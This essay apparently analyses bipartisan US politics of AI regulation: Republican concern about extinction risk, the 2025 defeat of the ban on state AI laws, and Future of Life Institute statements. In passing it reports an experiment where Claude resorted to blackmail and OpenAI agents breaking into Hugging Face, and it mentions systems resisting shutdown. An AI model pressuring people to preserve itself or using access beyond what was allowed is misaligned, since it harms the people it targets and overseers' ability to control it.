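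This argument reached Republicans who had come to the hearing to talk about China. Dusty Johnson of South Dakota said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Neal Dunn of Florida raised an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude resorted to blackmail. Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked about the risks of AI systems taking over AI research.

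At NatCon, Miller put the point in terms of immigration. He said that an administration determined to keep out foreigners was ignoring the "alien intelligences" that companies were growing in American data centres. He warned that these would take jobs, share none of the country's traditions and copy themselves far faster than people have children.

The standard reply is that China will build superintelligence if America does not. Trump takes this view, saying in September 2026 that he had no concerns about AI causing extinction but did worry about failing to "win AI", according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*. Miller answers with game theory. In an ordinary arms race, each side is better off arming whatever the other does. But if superintelligence destroys whoever builds it, neither side gains by building it, so neither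 would be tempted to cheat on a ban.

Miller's answer works only if both governments think ruin is very likely. Suppose a government believes it has an 80 percent chance of keeping control of AI and dominating the world, and a 20 percent chance of losing everything. It still gains on average by cheating, unless it considers losing everything more than four times as bad as dominating the world is good. So Miller and Trump disagree more about how likely people are to keep control of AI than about China.

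### The power of Silicon Valley

Bannon sees the issue as whether "the tech bros" or the American people run the country. A few unelected executives are making decisions that will change everyone's life. Many conservatives believe that the same industry has already silenced them online and harmed their children. They conclude that the public, through its government, should decide what these companies may release. A socialist could accept nearly all of this, which helps explain how Bannon and Sanders could share a stage.

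But distrust of the industry can also lead conservatives to reject warnings about extinction, because many of those warnings come from the industry. In September 2026, Republicans in Congress dismissed the predictions of apocalypse as a money grab, though they also distrusted the largest AI companies, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). Prior (2026), in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*, likewise found growing suspicion of the executives' motives. Stokes suspects regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. On the left, Roger McNamee, an investor who blames the Reagan era for deregulating business, voiced a similar suspicion. He told Woolf that AI companies began talking about doom because they had to seem revolutionary to raise trillions of dollars.

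Executives can profit from a warning that is true, so suspicion of their motives is weak evidence about the risk. But it makes their warnings awkward to cite. Miller uses the chief executives' warnings as evidence and, a few minutes later, calls the industry his audience's political enemy. That is consistent if the executives are admitting something that hurts them, but a listener who thinks fear helps sell AI has no reason to believe them.

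### Work and family

Miller's argument about work starts from AI companies' stated goal of building AI that can do any task a person can. He argues that such AI would also take the new jobs that economists often expect growth to create for displaced workers, because it would learn them faster than any person could retrain. Everyone would then live on welfare paid for by AI companies, and husbands and wives would no longer depend on each other for a living. He regards even this outcome as a disaster because he thinks work gives people dignity and holds families together.

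Hawley makes a less sweeping case. At NatCon he cited one chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, and called protecting children the "lodestar" for any rules. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told the conference that the right should learn from labour unions, which have long experience confronting new technology.

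A conservative could find all of this convincing and still put the chance of extinction at zero.

### The Humans First letter

In May 2026, more than 60 of Trump's supporters signed a letter asking him to require testing and government approval of the most powerful AI models before their release. Humans First, a conservative group chaired by the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, organised the letter. Bannon signed it and told Axios that "we must have mandatory testing and government approval" (*60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*). The White House preferred light regulation, and even its officials who supported testing had backed away from requiring government approval.

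Around three dozen of the signatories were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that Miller, Toscano, Steinhauser and a staff member at the Future of Life Institute also signed. Professional AI-safety advocates were therefore partly responsible for the letter, but they could not have supplied the church leaders' support on their own.

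The signatories compared powerful AI to nuclear materials and aircraft, which the government already controls or certifies. In the passage that Gizmodo quotes, they list possible risks to cybersecurity, infrastructure, finance, elections, biosecurity and the military, but not extinction or AI that escapes control. Testing for the listed risks would still require examining what a model can do before its release, so people with different fears could support the same procedure.

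Days later, Trump backed off an executive order on AI after technology billionaires objected, according to Fortune (2026). The Future of Life Institute published a poll that week in which 79 percent of Republican voters favoured government testing before release. So the letter's signatories could claim to speak for most of the party's voters, but the billionaires had more influence on the president.

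### What the politicians say and do

Republican politicians said more about extinction in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that Democrats led the calls for new rules and a smaller number of Republicans joined them. Ted Cruz, one of those Republicans, recalled asking Elon Musk for the odds that AI destroys humanity and being told 10 to 20 percent, according to International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*.

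Other Republicans had acted earlier. In July, Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu introduced a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had proposed an AI "bill of rights" and limits on sexual chatbots and data centres in December 2025, according to Florida Phoenix's *'Age of darkness and deceit'* (2025). *Ron DeSantis on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a collection of his statements, cites Politico for remarks he made that month attacking the idea that AI would supplant humans.

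| Politician | A position against progressives | Own words on AI | What they did | Source for the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley, senator | Defends Christian nationalism | People are "creatures—not gods" | Co-sponsored a bill to evaluate AI risks; opened an investigation of OpenAI | Senator Josh Hawley's office |
| Marsha Blackburn, senator | Voted against federal protection for same-sex marriage | Spoke of children, creators and conservatives | Dropped a compromise on the 2025 ban on state AI laws, then helped remove the ban | Her 2025 statement on the ban |
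| Nathaniel Moran, representative | Voted for Trump's 2025 tax and spending law | Humans must "keep the capability to control the technology we build" | Co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act | Rep. Ted Lieu's office |
| Ron DeSantis, governor | Signed a six-week abortion ban | On AI supplanting humans: "we have to reject that" | Proposed state AI rules and kept to them after Trump's order | *Ron DeSantis on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* |
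| Marjorie Taylor Greene, former representative | Sponsored a bill to criminalise gender-transition treatment for minors | The ban on state AI laws was "a violation of state rights" | Opposed the ban after voting for the bill that contained it | Woolf |
| Steve Bannon, strategist | Wants mass deportation | "We are summoning the demon" | Signed the 2025 statement and the Humans First letter | Blaze Media |
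| Ted Cruz, senator | Opposes new gun controls | "Holy crap", on Musk's odds that AI destroys humanity | Backed the ban on state AI laws; later supported work on a catastrophic-risk bill | International Business Times Australia |
| Anna Paulina Luna, representative | Led the 2023 censure of the Democrat Adam Schiff | Called for a "special session on AI" | Asked the Speaker to convene one | The Business Times |

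None of the eight politicians gives extinction as the main reason for their actions. Cruz speaks of it most plainly, but he presents it as something Musk told him. Luna asked for a special session in the week of Coxon's warning, so she was presumably thinking about extinction. Moran talks about control but not about what would happen if people lost it.

Extinction is one of several worries for Bannon. He told Blaze Media that AI was the most important thing ever to happen to Homo sapiens, but in the same interview he returned to the power of the "tech bros", and Axios describes his earlier warnings as about jobs. Hawley's speech at NatCon was mostly about workers, children and the power of a small elite, and his office's summary does not mention extinction. He has since moved closer to the subject of extinction. In September 2026 he opened an investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into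 Hugging Face, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

Blackburn and Greene objected to the ban on state AI laws for other reasons, but Greene added that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, which resembles Bannon's caution about irreversible change. DeSantis's motive is harder to determine, because someone who rejects the idea of AI supplanting humans may fear that it will happen or may simply despise the people who want it to.

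Less prominent Republicans have an even wider range of worries. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a House roundtable in April 2026. William Timmons of South Carolina asked about AI-generated pornography that uses real people's likenesses. John McGuire of Virginia feared that an AI system might stop American forces from killing someone because it had judged the killing immoral. He too was worried about machines that override human commands, but not about human extinction.

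### Is it only talk?

Much of what Republicans said in September 2026 was what economists call "cheap talk", meaning statements that carry no penalty for the speaker, whether or not he means them. Most Republican voters want more regulation of AI, so a senator who calls the technology scary on television is unlikely to offend them, and Congress was not about to make him vote on regulation. Cruz had tried a year earlier to stop the states from regulating AI. His alarm may be sincere, but his record gives little reason to think he would accept strict rules.

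Contradicting Trump is risky for Republicans, because he has often backed challengers against those who cross him. After he dismissed the dangers of AI as a hoax, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news network MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Their statements are better evidence of sincere concern than remarks he would have welcomed. However, almost every state had already held its 2026 primaries, so he could not back primary challengers against them before 2028. Some of the lawmakers may also have been thinking only of risks such as hacking, not extinction.

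The 2025 fight over the ban on state AI laws had higher stakes, because the ban was part of Trump's most important bill. Hawley opposed it early, when he could not know how many colleagues would join him. The Senate eventually removed it 99 to 1, and by then a senator risked nothing by voting with everyone else. Blackburn first negotiated a shorter ban with Cruz, then abandoned it after Bannon and others complained to her office. She may have decided that angering the populists would hurt her more than disappointing the White House.

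DeSantis took less of a risk than it seems. After Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, DeSantis insisted that Florida had a right to regulate but said his plans would be "very consistent" with the order, according to Fox Business' *DeSantis says Florida can regulate AI despite Trump's executive order*. Greene lost Trump's support in November 2025, but mainly over the Epstein files. The signatories of the Humans First letter praised Trump's leadership while asking him to change course.

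These acts show that some Republicans will resist Trump and the technology industry over AI. But the open fights were over states' powers and children's safety, so they aren't evidence that any Republican has suffered consequences over extinction risk.

Moran comes closest. He asked about automated AI research in June 2025, more than a year before Coxon's resignation made such questions common in Congress, and later backed a bill on keeping control of AI systems. Even he did not openly defy the president, because Trump had said he favoured kill switches. But a politician who only wanted attention would probably have chosen an easier subject in 2025, and Moran was still working on this one a year later.

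## How did a left-right coalition defeat the 2025 ban on state AI laws?

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. This is the clearest victory left and right have won together on AI policy. But few of the ban's opponents mentioned extinction, and many of the Republicans who voted to remove it had liked the idea behind it.

### Two pages of a budget bill

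The House version would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It would have stopped a state law on catastrophic risk as well as one on biased hiring software. The ban took up about 450 words, according to PolitiFact, in a bill of more than a thousand pages. The House passed the bill on 22 May by a single vote.

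Microsoft, Meta and other companies made the ban their top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Trump's advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it. The ban's supporters argued that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies and help China. Caldwell reports in *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025) that Speaker Mike Johnson also cited classified analysis and said Congress would regulate AI itself. Greene replied that she had yet to read a bill that would do so.

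Greene had voted for the budget bill in May. On 3 June she said that she had not known about the ban and would vote no if the bill returned from the Senate with the ban still in it. The bill had passed the House by one vote, so Republican leaders could not ignore her. Conservatives in the House Freedom Caucus also wrote a letter asking for the ban to be removed, according to Axios (2025).

### Why the ban needed almost every Republican

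Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. They held 53 seats, so they could pass the ban without Democrats if they voted together. But the Byrd rule bars anything not mainly about the budget from such a bill, which would exclude a plain ban on state laws.

Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. States could still regulate AI, but those that did would get nothing from a new 500-million-dollar fund for AI infrastructure, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). This appeared much weaker than the House version, because a rich state could refuse its share and keep its laws. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, argued that a loophole put the whole 42-billion-dollar federal broadband programme at risk. Cruz's office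 said only the smaller fund was affected.

The new wording backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), because opponents could now warn senators about rural internet as well as AI. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) lists the threat to broadband grants among Republican senators' reasons for resisting. A senator who voted to protect broadband money may have had no view on AI.

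If all 47 Democrats voted to remove the ban, and most seemed ready to, they needed only four Republicans. The Texas Tribune listed Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the ban's most ardent Republican critics. Hawley had promised early on to fight it (NOTUS, *Hawley Says He'll 'Do Everything I Can to Kill' the AI Provision*), and Paul had joined him by 12 June.

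State politicians made it politically safer for these senators to oppose the ban. In June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states asked the Senate to drop it. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* counts 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats among them. On 27 June, 17 Republican governors (2025) sent congressional leaders the same request, in a letter that praised the rest of the bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance". That letter made it hard to present the opposition as a left-wing project.

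### The deal that failed

Two days after the governors wrote, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise. The ban would last five years instead of ten and exempt state laws on deceptive business practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and a person's right to control the use of their name and likeness. The last exemption mattered in Tennessee, where the ELVIS Act protects musicians from AI copies of their voices.

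Blackburn was a good choice of partner for Cruz because she mainly wanted to protect children and artists, and exemptions might have satisfied her. No exemption could have satisfied Ron Johnson, who objected to any federal standard. Without Blackburn, the opponents had only 50 votes, from 47 Democrats and the three other Republican critics, and an amendment fails on a tie. The Senate Daily Press Gallery (2025) recorded three amendments that failed 50 to 50 in the same overnight session. The opponents might still have found another Republican, since Susan Collins of Maine co-sponsored the amendment that eventually passed.

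None of the listed exemptions was for catastrophic risk. States that took the money would still have had to stop enforcing laws aimed at AI models themselves, the laws that matter most for extinction risk. If Blackburn had accepted the exemptions, the ban might have survived in the form AI-safety advocates had most reason to fear.

The deal failed because its exemptions did not protect state laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The free-market R Street Institute defended the deal in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* as a clarification, arguing that the ban had never applied to general laws. Opponents thought companies would use the phrase "undue or disproportionate burden" to challenge almost any state law in court. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, said even the ELVIS Act was at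 risk. Its statement appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a collection of criticisms.

The populist right attacked the deal too. According to The Verge, nearly everyone thought the matter was settled by that Monday morning, when Mike Davis, a lawyer close to Trump, asked Bannon for the first hour of his *War Room* podcast to rouse its audience against the ban. Blackburn withdrew from the deal that day. She said the language was not acceptable to "those who need these protections the most", and joined Cantwell on an amendment to remove the whole provision.

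Cruz told the Senate that the deal would have "passed easily" and that Trump had called it "terrific". He blamed its failure on China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups. He left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had opposed it (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). About twenty minutes after he spoke, he voted to remove the ban.

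### What the opponents objected to

Democrats disliked almost everything in the budget bill, so their opposition to the ban was predictable. In *AI Civil Rights Act*, a Senate speech, Merkley (2025) complained that the House had blocked the states without proposing its own plan for AI's risks. Republican Ron Johnson said he was not a fan of the federal government and wanted to "let the states experiment", according to Spiegelstuff's *GOP squares off over AI ban* (2025). Fellow Republican Sen. Marsha Blackburn opposed the ban out of concern for children, creators and conservatives, according to her office's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025).

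| Opponent | Main objection | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 17 Republican governors | Loss of state power to protect residents, including from sexual deepfakes | Republican governors |
| Ron Johnson | Any federal standard on AI | Spiegelstuff |
| Josh Hawley | Loss of control over personal data and artists' work | NOTUS |
| Marsha Blackburn | Exploitation of children and Tennessee's musicians | Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office |
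| Marjorie Taylor Greene | States' rights, and ignorance of what AI will become | Caldwell |
| AFL-CIO, the main union federation | Workers left unprotected for ten years | NOTUS |
| Megan Garcia, who blames a chatbot for her son's suicide | Companies free to sell products that harm children | Brown and O'Brien |
| Jeff Merkley | A ban with no federal plan to replace state laws | Merkley |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | States unable to respond to new harms to workers and internet users | The Texas Tribune |

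Greene came closest to making an argument about extinction. She told the Daily Signal that even AI's creators did not know "if AI will kill us all". But she said she would vote no because the ban destroyed states' rights, an objection that would apply even if AI were harmless.

Some AI-safety advocates did raise the subject. The Alliance for Secure AI, which Steinhauser heads, planned to show viewers of Fox News streaming and Newsmax advertisements about conservative politicians, including Cruz, who had once worried about superhuman AI "going rogue". Others thought different arguments would work better. Americans for Responsible Innovation talked about jobs and online safety. Mark Beall, who warned Congress about superintelligence that same month, compared the ban to free-trade agreements, which he thought had also put innovation ahead of ordinary Americans.

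The governors wrote about copyright, deepfakes, consumer protection and jobs, and did not mention extinction or loss of control. Hawley and Blackburn didn't mention them either when explaining their opposition. The ban would probably have failed even if nobody had mentioned extinction that summer. AI-safety advocates still benefited considerably from its failure, because states remained free to pass laws on frontier developers, as California and New York have done.

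### Why 99 to 1 overstates the agreement

When NOTUS asked Republican senators about the House ban, most were receptive to its aims. Mike Rounds of South Dakota said he supported the concept because a "hodgepodge" of state rules would slow AI development. Yet every Republican senator except Thom Tillis of North Carolina, including Rounds, voted to remove the ban. So many senators are unlikely to have changed their minds about state regulation in a few weeks.

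Beall told Woolf that at about one in the morning everyone realised "the votes weren't there" to keep the ban. After that, senators who voted for it would have gained nothing, and future opponents could have accused them of siding with chatbot companies against children. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the ban, said that only hours earlier the ban had looked as if it might survive. Before the deal collapsed, most of the 47 Democrats and a handful of Republicans opposed the ban. That count is a better measure of the opposition than the final vote.

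Republican senators also had little to fear from Trump. Speaker Johnson and Cruz both claimed his support, but he said nothing specific about the ban in public, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025). Trump's allies also badly needed the bill, and removing the ban was an easy way to keep wavering Republicans on board. The bill passed the Senate 51 to 50 later that day, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, so one more Republican defection would have defeated it. Two more in the House would have done the same on 3 July, when it passed 218 to 214.

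### Trying again without a ban in the budget

The Trump administration next tried to put limits on state AI laws into the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and members are reluctant to oppose. Governors Sanders of Arkansas, Cox of Utah and DeSantis of Florida criticised the plan, according to Justin's *Republican governors criticize Trump push to ban state AI rules*. In a letter dated 26 November, the office of California Rep. Matsui (2025) urged the leaders of both parties to reject the plan and a proposed executive order.

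Congress left the ban out of the defence bill. IBTimes UK's *Republicans Split Over AI Rules* names Hawley, Blackburn and Ron Johnson among the Republicans who wanted the states to decide. In one way, opposing the ban was harder for them than in July, because the White House was now leading the campaign for it. But leaving a clause out of a bill takes no recorded vote, so nobody can count how many Republicans would have voted against the ban.

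Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband money that is not needed to build networks. The Senate had removed a similar condition from the budget bill five months earlier.

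A president can instruct federal agencies and withhold some money, but he cannot repeal a state law. The order therefore left each state law in force unless a court struck that law down or the state gave it up. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this objection within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). DeSantis and Hawley also objected, but neither could vote on the order.

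One state, Colorado, did back down. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over its 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. The federal lawsuit may have hastened the change, but AI companies had been lobbying against state regulation for years, so the change can't be attributed to the order alone.

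On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It had no legal force unless Congress turned it into law, which Congress had not done by late November. Matt Schruers's technology industry association welcomed its emphasis on American leadership, while EPIC called the framework "light on protection".

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, tried a different legal theory, called implied preemption. Courts sometimes find that federal law overrides a conflicting state law even where Congress never mentioned the states. On 1 July 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement that would apply this theory to laws like Colorado's original act. EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal in November,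 and even a final version would only set out the FTC's reading of the law, which a judge could reject.

The left-right coalition had beaten the ban by withholding votes, but the president needed no votes for any of this, so lawyers and state governments took over much of the opposition. Still, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the industry's year as a series of setbacks, and even the FRONTIER Act, the House bill closest to what the industry wanted, was being rewritten to let stricter state laws stand.

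### Blocking and building

A coalition can block a proposal without agreeing on what should replace it. The ban was unusually easy to oppose together because its defeat left each state free to choose its own rules. Texas could keep its law against AI child pornography, California could regulate frontier developers, and a Republican who wanted no rules at all could hope that his own state would pass none. To pass a federal law, these people would have to agree on one set of rules, or at least on a minimum.

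The ban's leading opponents already disagreed about federal AI regulation. Cantwell wanted a new federal framework that protected consumers. Blackburn did not oppose preemption in principle. Even in her statement celebrating the vote, she said states needed their powers only until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. By January 2026 she was promoting a single federal rulebook for AI, and she told Mitchell that Trump had asked her to introduce it. Ron Johnson wanted no federal standard at all.

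Passing an AI law also takes more votes than removing the ban did. In July 2025, the 47 Senate Democrats needed four Republicans to remove the ban. They would have needed 13 to bring an ordinary AI bill to a final vote, and the bill would then have needed Trump's signature.

Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation was more hopeful. He told Woolf that AI had united members of both parties in an unusual way, and pointed to the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act requires platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI fakes. Cruz steered it through Congress, and Melania Trump endorsed it. The act's passage shows that Republicans who disagree about state AI laws can pass a federal one, at least when the harm is narrow and hardly anyone will defend it.

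The Kids Online Safety Act was a better test, because it would place wider duties on technology companies. Blackburn wrote it with the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and the Senate leaders of both parties sponsored it. Two days after the ban's defeat, Blackburn said failure was "not an option" for the bill, but House Republican leaders still objected to how it dealt with online content.

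## Do people who share the fear agree on a remedy?

The coalition that beat the ban on state AI laws never had to agree on a federal law of its own. People from the left and right have since tried to set out shared demands. They signed a one-sentence statement in October 2025, endorsed a list of principles in March 2026 and met in Washington that September. The Future of Life Institute organised all three, so they are better evidence of how broad an alliance one organiser can assemble than of separate groups reaching the same view. The allies agree on a conditional ban on superintelligence and several limits on AI companies, but disagree about China, who should enforce the rules and how much AI development to stop.

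### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the institute published a one-sentence statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a later posting of the institute's press release, lists the best-known signatories. Besides Bannon, Bengio and Hinton, they include Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, five Nobel laureates and an adviser to the Pope on AI. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

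The May 2023 statement ranked extinction from AI with nuclear war but proposed no policy. The 2025 sentence proposes a policy without naming a danger, so a minister who objects to building a rival to man and an economist who expects mass unemployment could both sign it. The accompanying press release mentions extinction last in a list of concerns that starts with economic displacement.

The signatories also disagree about how much they asked for. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that experts want to ban superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The prohibition would end once its two conditions were met, so someone who expects scientists to solve the problem soon can read it as a safety rule, while someone who thinks they never will can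 read it as a permanent ban.

The sentence doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree or the public consents, or whether the prohibition should come from American law or a treaty. Exactly what the signatories would prohibit is also unclear. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes it as AI "vastly more capable than humans". A system could meet the institute's definition without meeting Bloomberg's.

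Developers can't be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so an enforceable rule would probably have to limit something easier to measure, such as the size of training runs. That limit could also block systems some signatories want. Johnnie Moore, the evangelical leader, told the institute that companies should "rapidly develop powerful AI tools" to cure diseases. He and a signatory who wants to stop all large training runs have endorsed the same sentence, but they would probably disagree about where to set the limit.

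### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

About 90 people attended a closed conference in New Orleans in January 2026. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), they did not know who else had been invited until they walked into the room, where church leaders sat next to union representatives. Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026) recounts that they ratified a text participants had written over several workshops, and that the institute published it on 4 March.

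The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles. The seven under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge" repeat the conditional ban on superintelligence and add an off switch for powerful systems. They also rule out systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The other 26 cover subjects including monopolies, children, family life, privacy, free speech and legal liability. The word "extinction" does not appear, and the closest reference is a call for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause "catastrophic harm".

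Labour and the left were well represented among the endorsers, with the American Federation of Teachers, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and Progressive Democrats of America. The endorsers on the right were the Institute for Family Studies, Humans First, Bannon and Beck. The Future of Life Institute also lists a German network for research on extraterrestrial intelligence as an endorser, so the number of names is a poor measure of the list's political weight.

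Signing the declaration committed nobody to much, because signatories only "agree with the spirit" of its principles. Even so, one signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, added a note that some of the provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy. Other principles would need at least as much work. A socialist could read the principle that the prosperity AI creates "should be shared broadly" as a call for public ownership, while a free-market conservative could read it as a call for more competition. Another principle calls for independent review of highly autonomous systems before anyone develops them, but it doesn't specify who would do the review or how autonomous a system must be to need one. The declaration also leaves out China and whether federal law should override state law, both of which divide the politicians who want AI rules.

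The test for allowing superintelligence changed slightly between the two texts. In October the signatories wanted scientists to agree that it "will be done" safely and controllably, while the declaration requires only that it "can be done" that way. If one laboratory found a safe method, that might satisfy the declaration even if its competitors ignored the method. The drafters may not have intended any difference, but it would matter in a statute.

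The institute polled 1,004 likely voters on the principles in February. Given two descriptions of how AI might develop, 89 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 73 percent of Trump's chose the one in which humans stay in charge, children and privacy are protected, and companies are held responsible for harm. The alternative was fast progress without heavy rules. Voters could have chosen the first description because of only one item in it, so the result doesn't show which laws they would accept.

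### The Pro-Human Assembly

The institute built the Assembly of 15 September 2026 around the declaration, but speakers had their own priorities. Curi (2026) interviewed two of them beforehand for *Scoop*. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, pointed to an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft that protects students' data from use in AI training. Megan Garcia wanted Congress to protect children, and said parents like her would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act.

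Sanders asked for much more. He urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, as Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*, reports. Elizabeth Warren, the progressive senator from Massachusetts, backed a pause the next day. Bannon, who spoke straight after Sanders, disagreed with him on most of the practical questions:

| Question | Sanders | Bannon | Source |
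|---|---|---|---|
| Who should act? | Congress, by passing a law | The president, by executive action | Scripps News |
| What about China? | A treaty with Beijing | No American chips or technology for China | Curi |
| Should development stop? | An immediate pause until scientists have developed safety rules | More time, and no "carte blanche" for companies | Scripps News |
| Who should hold the power? | The public, with binding international rules | American citizens, not "oligarchs" | WKAR, Scripps News, Curi |

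Bannon prefers executive action because he thinks Congress would take too long. An executive order is quick but requires a willing president, and the day before the Assembly Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Sanders's plan also depends on Trump. Sanders and Casar could introduce a bill without the White House, and did so on 23 September, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but only the president can negotiate a treaty, which two-thirds of the Senate would then have to approve.

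Sanders and Bannon both respond to the objection that China will overtake the United States if American AI development slows. Sanders wants China to slow down as well. Bannon wants to cut China off first and then turn to rules at home. He also wants to remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories, WKAR reports. The two approaches would be hard to combine. Beijing would have less reason to sign a pause with a government that was trying to cripple its AI industry, and each side would need to inspect the other's computing centres to check that a pause was holding. A negotiator could offer to lift chip controls in return for a verified pause, but Bannon asked for a complete break rather than leverage for a deal.

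The two are closer on what should happen to American companies. Bannon said AI could be a great technology, but in May he had signed the Humans First letter asking for mandatory testing and government approval before release. Withholding approval would in effect pause new releases, though companies could still train models and use them internally. Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, while the prohibition Bannon endorsed in 2025 could one day be lifted.

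Both would take power away from the companies, which Bannon accused of using the crisis to build a cartel, but they disagree about who should get that power. Sanders wants binding international rules, which would be awkward for the national conservatives who took up AI safety because they want their country to control its own affairs.

Other politicians at the Assembly had less detailed or narrower remedies. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman from Texas, put humans first, disagreed with Trump and doubted the motives of AI chief executives, according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026). A legislator with those opinions could still vote either way on most AI bills. Blackburn and Blumenthal, who also spoke, already work together on the Kids Online Safety Act, but that bill deals with children's safety rather than loss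 of control.

### Ends against the middle

Political scientists call a vote "ends against the middle" when legislators from opposite wings oppose the same bill for opposite reasons. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, built a statistical model of such votes and tested it on survey answers, Supreme Court decisions and votes in the Congress elected in 2018.

The usual methods for estimating ideology from votes place every legislator on a line from left to right. They assume that each legislator votes for the bill or the existing law, whichever is closer to their own position. Everyone on one side of the midpoint between the two would therefore vote yes, and everyone on the other side would vote no. If legislators voted this way, the far left and the far right would hardly ever vote together against the centre.

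In a 2020 draft of the paper, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery report that after more than 540 votes, a standard method wrongly ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a democratic socialist from New York, among the most conservative Democrats in the House because she so often voted with Republicans against her own party. In February 2019, for instance, Republicans opposed a bill to end a partial government shutdown because it did not fund a border wall, while liberal Democrats opposed it because it did not cut enough money from border detention.

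In Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's model, a no vote can reflect either of two hidden responses, "too far left for me" or "too far right for me", and the probability of a no vote is the sum of the two. Legislators are most likely to vote yes when their position matches the bill's, and less likely the further they are from it in either direction. The model places Ocasio-Cortez among the most liberal members of the House, as her public positions suggest.

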